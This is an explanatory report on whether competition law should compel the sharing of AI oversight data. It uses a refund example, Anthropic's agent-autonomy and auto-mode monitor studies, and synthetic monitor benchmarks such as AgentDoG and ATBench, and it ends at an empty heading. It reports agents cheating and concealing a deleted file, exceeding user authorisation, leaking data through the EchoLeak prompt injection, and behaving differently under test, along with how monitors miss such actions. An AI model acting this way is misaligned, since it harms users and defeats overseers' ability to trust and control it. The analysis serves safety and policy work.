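# Competition Policy and the Sharing of AI Safety Data

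## What AI safety data are and why exclusive control might matter

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to act, for example by running code, sending messages or filling in forms. Companies that run agents at scale collect records of what the agents did, what went wrong or nearly went wrong, and when people approved, refused or interrupted an action. These records are called oversight data because people use them to supervise agents and build better safeguards. Most are held on private servers. Competition policy, the law on how firms may gain and use market power, is relevant because the companies that hold these records also compete to sell agents. Governments have already ordered firms to share data in search, banking and chemicals, and they could do the same with oversight data. Requiring companies to share it would make sense if exclusive control limited the ability to run agents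 safely to a few companies, and if sharing spread that ability without greatly reducing the supply of records.

### The records that one refund leaves

Suppose a retailer uses an AI agent to handle refunds. A small software company built the agent on a language model rented from a large developer. A shopper complains that the shop charged her twice for a £48 kettle. The agent looks up the order, misreads the amount and proposes a refund of £480. Any payment above £100 needs a person's approval, so a clerk sees the proposal, refuses it and types "wrong amount". The agent tries again with £48 and the payment goes through.

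Nobody lost money, but the episode left several kinds of record in several places.

| Kind of record | In the refund case | Who probably holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory: the full step-by-step record of one task, with tool calls and results | Everything from the complaint to the payment | The software company; the model developer has the model's inputs and outputs |
| Human decision to approve, refuse or interrupt | The clerk's refusal, with its reason | The software company and perhaps the retailer |
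| Near miss: an event that could have caused harm but did not | The £480 that almost went out | The retailer, if anyone writes it up |
| Incident: an event in which an AI system caused harm or took a seriously unintended action | None here; a paid £480 would have been one | The retailer, and the others only if it tells them |

The £100 rule is a crude example of a monitor, a model or rule that reads an agent's actions and flags unsafe ones. A better monitor would have compared the refund with the order, and a company would use records like the clerk's refusal to build it.

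A model developer may see only part of what an agent does. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), which proposes a method for tracing agents to their operators, describes a vendor that sees the calls to its model but not the agent's runtime, tools or preprocessing. In the refund case, the developer learns of the refusal only if the software passes it back to the model as input. A developer can see more when it also supplies the agent, as Anthropic does with Claude Code, a programming agent. Anthropic's *Monitoring* documentation explains how customers can send records of their use to their own collector. This export omits the text of prompts and the details of tool calls unless the customer switches them on, and Anthropic collects separate operational data for itself. In Anthropic's specification, each permission decision produces an event that records the tool, the decision (accept or reject) and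 whether a setting, an automated script or the user made it. The event has no field for the reason, although the reason ("wrong amount" in the clerk's refusal) is the part that would help anyone else.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to keep fuller logs, covering inputs, tool calls, outcomes and reasoning traces, including plans that the agent rejected. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reported that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected violation of its rules, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers opt for no retention at all. For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act requires the provider and the deployer each to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise (*Agentic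 process evidence*, 2026). A refund agent would probably not count as high-risk. Even where the rule applies, the logs stay with the firm that keeps them.

### Why a firm can fence off what everyone could use

Economists call data non-rival because one company can use them without leaving less for others. The same record of a refusal can train monitors at fifty companies. A firm can still exclude others by keeping the record on its own servers and forbidding customers and staff to pass it on.

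Some of a company's reasons for keeping safety data to itself are legitimate. Logs contain personal details, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cites research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data that organisations had pseudonymised or aggregated. Incident reports can also reveal business secrets. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) describes an attacker who provokes an incident at a company with a duty to report, solely so that the report will expose confidential information.

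How much a company gains by keeping its data exclusive depends on the returns to data, meaning how much a product or monitor improves with more data. Returns usually fall. A monitor improves less from the thousandth example of a refund refused for a wrong amount than from the tenth. Rare failures complicate this because large companies see them much sooner and more often. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 tasks, a company that runs 10,000 tasks a year should expect to see it about once a decade, while a company that runs 100 million should see it about a thousand times a year. The large company may have learned all it can from that failure before the small one has seen it at all. Its records of the failure can therefore be useful to the small company even when they have almost no remaining safety value to the large one.

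If the advantage lasts because rivals can neither obtain nor replace the data, the firm has a data moat. Economists disagree about what counts as a barrier to entry, a related idea. Loosely, it is any cost that a newcomer must bear and an established firm has already met. Abbott and Marar, in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2026), a paper from the market-oriented Mercatus Center, apply a stricter test, under which an entry cost counts only if it hinders entry in a way that leaves consumers worse off than a legal remedy would. Calling oversight data a barrier under this test requires first showing that the remedy does more good than harm. The test is also limited to effects on consumers, although an agent's accident may harm someone who bought nothing.

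### Market power and repeated accidents

Exclusive control of AI safety data raises two worries that are often voiced together, though either could be true without the other. One is that rivals cannot compete without the data. The other is that accidents recur because their lessons stay private.

If one company ran every refund agent in the country, studied each near miss and corrected all its agents overnight, the £480 mistake would happen only once, because every agent that might repeat it would belong to that company. The company would also have a monopoly, since no rival could match its monitor, and it could charge what it liked. If twenty companies of equal size ran the agents instead, and none had an edge over the others, competition would be healthy. But if each company discovered the mistake for itself, fixed it and told nobody, twenty retailers would overpay before all the agents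 were corrected.

The remedies differ too. A rival that wants to train a competitive monitor may need thousands of trajectories and a steady supply of new ones. A one-page notice might be enough to stop the £480 mistake from spreading, and a regulator could circulate such notices without changing anyone's market share.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) helps explain why firms do not send these notices unprompted. Developers know which safety problems arose during development and how their models performed in internal evaluations, but much of this never reaches outsiders. The report accepts that secrecy about training data can protect intellectual property, competitive position and model security, but notes that it can also hide problematic practices. It treats weak incentives as a separate problem. Many harms fall on third parties, and a company that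 delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious one. Both the secrecy and the weak incentives can exist without a monopoly.

### The argument in five links

The case for compulsory sharing, in its full form, runs as follows.

1. Real records improve oversight.
2. Substitutes are poor. These include public reports, deliberate testing and synthetic data, meaning artificial records that a model or simulator generates.
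3. Rivals cannot get the records.
4. A few firms hold most of them.
5. Sharing helps more than it weakens the incentive to collect.

If each of the five links in this chain had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, all five would hold only about one time in three. The worry about market power depends on the fourth link, but the safety worry does not, as the example of the twenty refund companies shows.

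The first link has decent support, at least where people do the learning. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) points out that a test score records what an agent achieved, and that only the logs show how and why. For example, researchers found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, called EchoLeak, through which hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant disclose private data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but as Ezell and colleagues explain, the public advisories omitted the details that would show why the assistant complied. To judge the fix, an investigator would want the email, the intermediate prompts, the reasoning traces and the log of changes to the software.

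It is less clear that one firm's records improve another firm's agents. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) raises a related difficulty about imitation between models. The imitator trains on situations that the original model reaches, but in use its own mistakes lead it into situations where it has no guidance. A monitor trained on one agent's errors could similarly do poorly on another's.

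Outsiders have assembled limited but useful substitutes for companies' internal data. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) contains a primary set of 336 records drawn from public reports. Comparing these with InjecAgent, a set of tests built around attacks, showed that such tests miss failures that occur with no attacker present. The paper warns against reading its records as rates of failure in real use, since they reflect what people chose to disclose. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) identifies the missing part as the subtle failures that companies regularly discover internally, for which no common collection exists. The £480 refund would be one such failure.

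The third link applies differently to outsiders and rivals. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) lists logs from real use among seven advantages that AI companies hold over those who seek evidence from them, such as parties to a lawsuit. A researcher or a court has no agents of its own to log, whereas a rival starts collecting logs with its first customer. But the rival lacks the volume of logs needed to capture rare cases.

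In its July 2026 opinion on *AI agents*, France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, put the combined market share of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic above 84%. It judged that firms with a range of linked products have usage data that competitors cannot reasonably replicate, and that data quality is a lesser obstacle for specialised agents. But market share is a rough guide to who holds oversight data. The authority's examples of agent use include writing emails and creating images, which may never require human approval. In the refund case, three parties held records, and the model developer saw the least. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds the same division in the AI Act, which separates model providers, system providers and deployers. The paper stresses that managing risk depends on knowledge passing between them. Some valuable records may therefore be scattered among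 thousands of customers, which would make them hard to obtain even without a monopoly.

### The dispute over data and market power

One of two rival predictions in the wider debate about AI and data is that control over data reinforces itself. In *Layered Data, Layered Power*, Radsch (2026) of the Open Markets Institute, a think tank critical of monopolies, divides AI data into four layers: a firm's own data, including usage logs; data it licenses; material from the open web; and synthetic data. On this view, each layer raises the value of the others. A firm that controls a widely used product also controls the next round of data, because use generates records, records improve the product, and a better product attracts more use. Synthetic data do not remove this advantage, since making good synthetic data requires a good model and good real data.

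Applied to oversight data, this predicts a widening gap between the leading company and its rivals. The company with the most agents at work sees the most refusals, builds the best monitor, wins the most cautious customers and so sees still more refusals. It also produces the most realistic artificial near misses. Handing rivals a single batch of old logs would achieve little, because the leader would keep gaining customers and data. Radsch adds, from the economic literature, that dominance is more likely when a product learns both across users and within each user's account. A refund monitor could learn from every retailer's mistakes and also learn each retailer's own rules, and a retailer that switched would lose the monitor's knowledge of its rules.

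Abbott and Marar predict the reverse. They observe that OpenAI and Anthropic rose without the large platforms' user data, and that by November 2024 seventeen laboratories had produced models better than the original GPT-4. They argue that past a certain point extra data add little, and that having the right data matters more than having a lot. For example, a face-recognition system learns more from 100,000 varied faces than from a million of a single sex or race. This suggests that a newcomer could soon catch up on oversight data with a modest, well-chosen set of near misses, supplemented with synthetic ones. Abbott and Marar concede that synthetic data cannot fully replace real data and that compulsory sharing could make it cheaper to compete. Their main objection is that firms will gather less data if rivals can use the results for free, so some useful data would never exist.

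Their evidence comes mostly from data for training general models, much of it taken from the public web, whereas a competitor's records of refused refunds are not public. The point about the right data could also support either side, since a rare near miss may be exactly the right data. The objection about incentives applies more to investigations than to raw logs. Agents produce raw logs as a by-product of running, and a duty to share would not stop that. But somebody must pay to investigate a near miss and write down its cause, and a firm that expects to hand over the result might investigate less. Radsch's account is limited in a different way, because it is a conceptual framework with Google's search business as its main example and does not estimate how much each additional record improves a product. If returns fall quickly, the loop can run for years without producing much of a lead.

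*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) comes closest to arguing that oversight data themselves form a moat. It separates data that make work cheaper to do from data that make work cheaper to check. It predicts that general models will erode the value of the first kind, while the second kind, such as near-miss logs and the reasons an engineer blocked a release, will form a defensible moat. The argument is theoretical, and its examples are records that an ordinary company keeps about its own work, so the moat might protect a retailer as easily as a model developer. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* calls the durability of AI companies' data moats an open empirical question, and no study appears to have measured a moat built on oversight data. A direct test would be to train the same monitor twice, once on a single firm's records and once on records pooled from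 several firms, and count the unsafe actions each version catches at a company that contributed no data.

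## Anthropic's records of how people supervise its agents

Such a test would need records that companies keep private, and outsiders know little about them beyond what the companies publish. The most detailed account of one company's records is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which draws on two collections.

One collection is a sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, through which other firms' software sends requests to Claude, the company's language model. A tool call is a single action by an agent, such as running a command or sending a message. The sample covers thousands of customers, but the researchers had to analyse each call by itself and could not follow an agent through a task. The other collection comes from Claude Code, where they could follow whole sessions. They used about 500,000 of these sessions for some measures.

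Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the records themselves, so they had Claude read each one and answer set questions, such as how much harm an action could do and whether a person was involved. They then grouped similar API calls and left out any group with too few calls or customers. This protects customers, but it also removes anything that only a few of them encountered, which likely includes rare failures.

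### Approvals and interruptions

At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, but they could turn these requests off. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions (a turn is one stretch of work between Claude's starting and stopping). Anthropic thinks beginners check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Another possible explanation it gives is that experienced users attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

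Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had received enough help to carry on alone. Anyone searching these records for near misses would have to pick them out from a much larger number of routine interruptions.

On the API, 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Anthropic treats the figures on human involvement as upper limits because Claude sometimes counted a person as involved when nobody was. About 8,000 calls in the sample, or 0.8%, appeared irreversible. Most of these were probably harmless, since even an ordinary email to a customer counts as irreversible.

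### Who holds a complete record

Anthropic cannot see agents that run on other developers' models. On its own API, it cannot reliably join separate requests into sessions, and it sees little of the systems that customers build around Claude. If an agent orders a financial trade, Anthropic cannot tell whether the trade went through, whether a person reviewed the order later, or whether the episode was a test. Several of the riskiest groups of actions in the study looked like security tests.

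Claude Code gives a much fuller view, but it too shows only what happens during a session. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions from some 235,000 people. The researchers could check whether software tests passed or whether the user expressed satisfaction, but not whether anyone went on to use the code.

So the largest holders of data may have no complete record of most agents' work, as in the refund case. If only model developers had to share data, they would supply whole sessions from their own products, mostly programming sessions in Anthropic's case. They would supply mainly fragments from customer service, finance or medicine. To get whole sessions in those fields, the duty would also have to cover the firms that build and use the agents.

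### Fifty-two real failures

Programming is therefore the field where Anthropic should have the most useful failures. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an idea of how many it could use. Users were accepting 93% of approval requests, and the company worried that they had stopped paying attention. In auto mode, a monitor makes these decisions instead. It reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed action, and blocks the action if it looks dangerous and the user has not authorised it. The monitor does not see the agent's explanations, so they cannot lead it to a bad decision.

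Anthropic tested the monitor on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Number of actions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Artificial attempts to send private data outside | 1,000 | Missed 5.7% |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | 52 | Missed 17% |

The last set is the most realistic test of danger and by far the smallest. The monitor missed about nine of the set's 52 actions, or 17%. With so few cases, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%, so even Anthropic could estimate only roughly how often its monitor would fail. The company says the set is small because Claude has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and someone then has to capture and label the attempt.

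The 52 cases came only from sessions in which an Anthropic employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so they do not include everything that went wrong. Customers' sessions probably contained many more failures, but the company does not use all of those sessions freely. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) examined customer sessions from May and June that a safety system had flagged, and only from accounts that had opted in to such use. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Usable failures are therefore scarce partly because labelling them takes work and customers must consent, so a company with ten times the traffic will not necessarily have ten times as many usable cases.

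Outsiders can find more failures than this in public, but at lower quality. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. A classifier rated 121 of them severe. The site's operators warn that the reports are unverified, and forum complaints rarely include the full trajectory a developer would need to test a monitor.

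Anthropic has also published much of what it learned from its own failures. Its account describes incidents from an internal log, including an agent that deleted remote copies of code after misreading an instruction and another that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Any user can print the monitor's default rules, which list more than twenty kinds of action to block. A competitor could write similar rules without seeing any trajectories, but it would not have the 52 real cases to test them on.

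More log entries that record only "accept" or "reject" might not have helped with the nine or so misses, because such entries do not show how much the user meant to allow. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user who asks Claude to tidy up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

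### What an approval is worth

Logged approvals are also weak evidence that an action was safe. In an experiment that Anthropic reported in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers worked on programming tasks in a specially prepared environment. Partway through, the text of one approval request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They had no projects of their own at stake, so they may have been more careless than people at work. But real users approve 97% of requests, and a monitor trained on those approvals could learn the users' inattention along with their judgement.

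Anthropic got this result from an experiment it paid for, not from its private logs, so a rival with enough money could repeat it.

The logs will record fewer human decisions from now on. In August, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. The monitor asks for a person's approval only in some cases, such as after it has blocked three actions in a row, so newer logs will consist largely of one model's decisions about another model's actions. A company that uses such a monitor from the start may never collect a record of human approvals like the one Anthropic has from earlier years. Given the experiment, though, lacking those approvals may matter less than lacking the refusals.

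### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a particular failure occurs once in a million sessions. The chance that a company sees no case of it in *n* sessions is (1 − 1/1,000,000)ⁿ, or about e^(−n/1,000,000), so its chance of seeing at least one is about 1 − e^(−n/1,000,000).

| Sessions | Expected cases | Chance of seeing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (one small company) | 0.1 | 9.5% |
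| 1,000,000 (ten small companies together) | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 (one large company) | 10 | 99.995% |

Anthropic's sample of 400,000 sessions would have had about a one-in-three chance of containing the failure.

There is a 63% chance that at least one of the ten small companies will see the failure, whether or not they share data. If they pool their data, all ten learn from the first case. Otherwise, a company learns only if it sees the failure itself, which has a 9.5% chance of happening.

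The large company gains almost nothing by joining the small companies' pool, since it was nearly certain to see the failure anyway. It has more to gain when failures are rarer. If a failure occurs once in 100 million sessions, the large company has only a 9.5% chance of seeing it alone, and ten companies of that size would gain as much from a pool as the small ones did in the first case.

Testing a monitor takes more than one case. A company would need about 52 million sessions to collect 52 examples of this failure alone. Anthropic also had 52 cases, but they covered several kinds of failure.

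These figures assume that every company's agents fail in the same way and at the same rate. If each model makes its own mistakes, ten small companies that pool their records have ten separate collections of 100,000 sessions, and the chance of seeing any one model's failure stays at 9.5%. The formula also treats sessions as independent, but a faulty update or a new kind of attack can cause a burst of failures in one week and none for months afterwards. If the average rate stays the same, such bursts make it more likely that a small company sees no failures.

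Somebody also has to notice the failure. The paid testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If people noticed failures at that rate, the ten small companies' joint chance would drop from 63% to 13%, and the large company's to 74%. Visible damage would reveal some of the rest. Automated checks help, but they can miss cases too. The UK government's AI Security Institute uses a model to search test trajectories for cheating, and treats its counts as lower bounds for this reason. However, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a public list from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports no agent that effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all the incidents it analysed, if anyone had applied it. A small company that reads its logs carefully could therefore learn more than a large one that only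 stores them.

### Do companies with more records have safer models?

If holding many such records made agents much safer, the companies with the most users should tend to have the best-behaved models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, allows a rough check. One of its tests gives agents ordinary tasks and measures the share of runs in which they cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan has tested 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

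| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic took the seven best places, which fits the idea that records help. Google fits it less well, because it is also a market leader but its models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% to 4.1% between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Differences this large within one company suggest that training methods, model size or the effort spent on preventing cheating matter a great deal, whatever records the company holds. Anthropic may also have made better use of its records for the later model.

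The comparison cannot show whether oversight records cause safer behaviour, mainly because companies do not publish how many they hold or how they use them in training. Market share is a poor substitute for those numbers. Cause could also run the other way, since cautious customers may prefer agents that rarely cheat and so supply their developers with more records. The 20 models come from far fewer developers, and models from the same developer probably share much of their training, so there are fewer than 20 independent cases. The scores are also uncertain. For example, Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5.

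The ranking also depends on the test. Google's newest models were among the strongest when Gray Swan measured resistance to instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. Anthropic's alignment researchers warn that differences in rates between models in their own audits may partly reflect the test setup, and that a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

The most direct use of oversight data is to build monitors, which even a precise ranking would leave out. Gray Swan's score measures how often an agent cheats. A company could use its records to catch more of its agents' dangerous actions, as Anthropic tried to do with auto mode. This could make the agents safer for customers without improving the underlying model's score.

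## Artificial agent records as a substitute for private ones

A company with few incidents of its own can have language models write fictional ones. If a monitor trained on fiction worked as well as one trained on private logs, rivals would have a good substitute, which would weaken the case for compulsory sharing. The most developed attempt comes from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, whose researchers built AgentDoG, a small monitor trained on artificial trajectories, and ATBench, a set of 1,000 artificial trajectories for testing monitors. *AgentDoG* (2026) and *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describe nearly the same method for producing the training and test trajectories.

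### Writing an accident that never happened

The method starts from a list of ways things can go wrong. The list has eight risk sources (where the danger enters), 14 failure modes (what the agent does wrong) and ten kinds of harm, which makes 1,120 possible combinations. A developer who wanted artificial versions of the £480 refund would follow roughly these steps.

1. The program picks a risk source, a failure mode and a harm. Here they would be a flaw in the agent itself, wrong values passed to a tool, and financial loss.
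2. It draws suitable tools from a library, such as an order lookup and a payment service. AgentDoG's library had about 10,000 tools.
3. A language model plans the task, puts the steps in order and marks the point where the danger appears.
4. Models then write each step in turn: the shopper's complaint, the agent's actions and the tools' replies. No shop or payment system exists, so each reply is a model's guess at what real software would return.
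5. From the same plan, the ATBench generator writes an unsafe version, in which the £480 goes out, and a safe one, in which the agent notices the mismatch. A monitor that sees both has to learn what the agent did wrong, and not merely that refunds are risky.
6. Automatic rules remove malformed tool calls. A language model then removes implausible stories and those that do not match the chosen risk. AgentDoG's developers kept about 52% of what they generated.

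Li and colleagues also had five graduate students from the author team check all 1,000 ATBench trajectories. The students changed the verdict of safe or unsafe in only five cases but corrected 165 of the more detailed labels, so the generator was much better at writing a recognisably unsafe trajectory than at classifying what had gone wrong in it.

Some of the stories are subtle. In one, an agent sets up a customer support group early in the conversation. Later it reuses the group's identifier to remove a colleague and starts unassigning 14 open tickets, without asking for confirmation. A monitor that read only the last message could easily miss the problem.

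### Scores and false alarms

Researchers usually grade monitors by F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged trajectories that really are unsafe. Recall is the share of unsafe trajectories that the monitor flags. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

On ATBench, AgentDoG had a precision of 59.2% and a recall of 88.9%, for an F1 of 71.1%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a far more general model, scored 76.7%. AgentDoG's developers started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model that scored 25.5%. Comparing AgentDoG with Qwen3-4B, a different version without safety training of this kind that scored 11.9%, exaggerates the effect of the training.

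The laboratory has since released a successor. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) reports results for several versions, including one trained to give both a verdict and a diagnosis. The published percentages imply the following counts.

| Monitor | Unsafe trajectories flagged (of 497) | Safe trajectories flagged (of 503) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 32 | 9 | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 76 | 22 | 25.5% |
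| AgentDoG | 442 | 305 | 71.1% |
| AgentDoG 1.5 | 399 | 178 | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 433 | 199 | 76.7% |
| AgentDoG 1.5, verdict and diagnosis | 376 | 95 | 77.7% |
| A rule that flags everything | 497 | 503 | 66.4% |

The rule in the last row, which flags every trajectory, needs no training and scores only about five points below AgentDoG. Much of AgentDoG's gain over its starting model came from flagging far more trajectories, both safe and unsafe, including 61% of the safe ones. The best version of AgentDoG 1.5 is a real improvement, since it wrongly flags 19% of the safe trajectories and still catches three-quarters of the unsafe ones.

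Even 19% would be a lot in practice. Half of ATBench's trajectories are unsafe, whereas a working agent might do something unsafe once in 1,000 tasks. At that rate, the best version would raise about 250 false alarms for each unsafe task it caught, and the original AgentDoG about 680. The real numbers would probably be lower, because many of ATBench's safe trajectories contain a danger that the agent resisted, and ordinary tasks are easier to recognize as safe. A newcomer can at least measure false alarms itself, since it starts collecting ordinary, harmless logs with its first customer.

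AgentDoG may also have an advantage on ATBench because the two share authors, a list of risks and a generator. The developers kept the tools in the original test separate from those in the training data, but AgentDoG could still have learned the generator's patterns. On an earlier ATBench with 500 shorter trajectories, AgentDoG scored 93.0% and GPT-5.2 scored 90.7%. On the harder set of 1,000, AgentDoG scored 71.1% and GPT-5.2 scored 71.8%. AgentDoG's score fell three points more than GPT-5.2's, which would fit a small advantage of this kind.

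### How real the test records are

Li and colleagues tried to rule out this problem with a transfer test. They generated 2,000 new trajectories, trained another small model (Qwen3.5-4B) on them, and tested it on R-Judge, an older collection of agent records from a different team. They also measured how often the model could diagnose unsafe ATBench trajectories.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
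|---|---|---|
| R-Judge, accuracy | 81.0% | 87.6% |
| R-Judge, F1 | 82.0% | 87.3% |
| ATBench, correct risk source | 6.6% | 32.2% |
| ATBench, correct failure mode | 3.0% | 12.3% |
| ATBench, correct harm | 8.2% | 31.5% |

The model made about a third fewer mistakes on R-Judge. The paper concludes that the artificial data capture patterns that carry over to real agent records.

*R-Judge* (2024) presents a curated set of interaction records with human labels. According to its website, trained annotators cross-checked every label, and the records follow a standard format in which an agent alternates between thinking and acting. The human judgements are real, but this does not establish that the events happened to customers. In one record, the agent is a psychological counsellor for a 14-year-old boy and his mother, which reads more like a scenario written for a test than a company's log. The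 improvement shows that the model learned more than the quirks of one generator, but whether it would do as well on private logs remains open.

*RePolicy* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a harder test, running AgentDoG and 18 other outside systems on six collections of agent records. One collection, OpenAgentSafety, contains 289 records of agents using real browsers, file systems and messaging platforms, although the tasks were staged. AgentDoG's F1 was 49.0% there, against 80.2% on R-Judge. GPT-5.4 scored only 55.6% on OpenAgentSafety, so these records are hard for monitors in general, and training on artificial records cannot fully explain AgentDoG's low score. But 189 of the 289 records are unsafe, so flagging every record as unsafe would have scored 79.1%, higher than any monitor in the study. Averaged over all six collections, AgentDoG scored 79.7%, and flagging everything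 would have scored 79.8%.

Scores from different papers are not comparable, even when the tests have the same name. Jiang and colleagues, who used different selections of records and different prompts, reported a score of 96.8% for GPT-5.4 on ATBench, 20 points higher than Li and colleagues reported.

RePolicy, the monitor that Jiang and colleagues built, also learned from artificial trajectories. It first chooses the relevant safety rules from a library and then judges the agent by them. For a refund agent, one rule might be that a refund must match the order. RePolicy started from the same small model as AgentDoG, which scored 11.5% on OpenAgentSafety. Training on 5,000 artificial examples raised this to 72.2%, well above GPT-5.4. A further round of training, which rewarded the model for correct answers on artificial cases, improved its results on the other five collections but lowered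 its OpenAgentSafety score to 62.8%. Artificial records can therefore greatly improve the monitoring of agents that use real tools, but a developer who tunes a monitor on them may make it worse at that job without noticing, unless the developer also has realistic records to test it on. Anthropic's auto mode monitor likewise did better on artificial cases than on real ones, although the two sets covered different kinds of misbehaviour.

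A fair comparison would train the same monitor on equal numbers of real and artificial records, repeat this at several sizes, and test every version on real failures. No such comparison appears to exist for agent monitors. The transfer test used only one quantity of artificial data and had no real data to compare it with. It showed that 2,000 artificial records are better than none, but nobody knows how many real records would be equally useful.

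The results for AgentDoG 1.5 suggest that the quantity of data matters less than its selection, which fits Abbott and Marar's view of AI data. Its developers estimated how far each example would push the model towards correct judgements and kept only about 1,000, whereas the original AgentDoG drew on a dataset of more than 100,000. Selection cannot fully explain the results, however, because the developers also used a newer starting model and had GPT-5.4 write out the reasoning behind each verdict. That last step supports Radsch's point that good synthetic data require a good model. A small company that trains its monitor this way relies less on the leading companies' logs but still needs one of their models.

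### Failures missing from the list

A generator can produce failures that nobody has observed by combining known elements in new ways. With 1,120 combinations of risk and thousands of tools, some of its scenarios have probably never happened. But somebody has to add a new kind of failure to the list before the generator can produce it.

AgentDoG illustrates this. Its original list of risks could not properly describe the failures of newer agents such as Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and OpenClaw, which acts across a person's applications and remembers earlier sessions. The researchers added categories for AgentDoG 1.5, such as bypassing an approval, contaminating the agent's memory and destroying files in a programming project. The training pool then covered 15 risk sources, 21 failure modes and 11 harms. After further training on records in the new formats, the monitor was tested on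 two artificial sets of 500 trajectories each, and it correctly judged 80% of those from Codex and 84% of those from OpenClaw. Adapting the monitor was fairly easy once people had described the risks.

The filtering makes unplanned discoveries even less likely. If the simulated agent makes a mistake other than the planned one, the filter is supposed to reject the trajectory because its events no longer match its labels. This keeps the training data clean but discards unexpected mistakes. Simulated tools have a similar weakness. A real payment service might time out, report a failure and send the money anyway, but a simulated one will do this only if a model generates that behavior.

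Simulated users also make requests that are a little too complete. Three graduate students rated the realism of ATBench trajectories at 4.09 out of 5 on average, and the users' requests scored lowest, at 4.02. Li and colleagues suggest that simulated users put all the background and conditions into one message, while real users write less or spread it over several turns. The difference in score is small, but a simulated user who states every condition at the start gives a monitor little practice at judging what a user has agreed to, and Anthropic's monitor went wrong most often on that judgment.

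### Side effects of training agents on artificial records

Companies can also use artificial trajectories to train the agent itself, so that it behaves safely without a monitor. AgentDoG 1.5 tested this on a small model, mixing 28,705 artificial examples of safe behaviour with ordinary examples of tool use. The model's score on a test of harmful behaviour fell from 57% to 20%, but its success rate on one test of ordinary tasks fell from 49% to 6%. Such a low success rate could itself reduce harmful behaviour, and it would put off most customers. Training on the ordinary examples alone reduced the success rate to 25%, so the safety examples account for only part of the loss.

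Artificial records can also pass on unwanted tendencies. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (Dixit, July 2026) reported that a model trained on artificial trajectories containing harmful actions leaked confidential information in 24.9% of test runs, up from 4.6%. Removing every harmful action from the training data only lowered the rate to 24.6%. Trajectories written as harmless from the start still raised the rate from 4.6% to 15.5%. The experiment covered only one model and used a single prompt for each test scenario.

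### Finding a failure and fixing it

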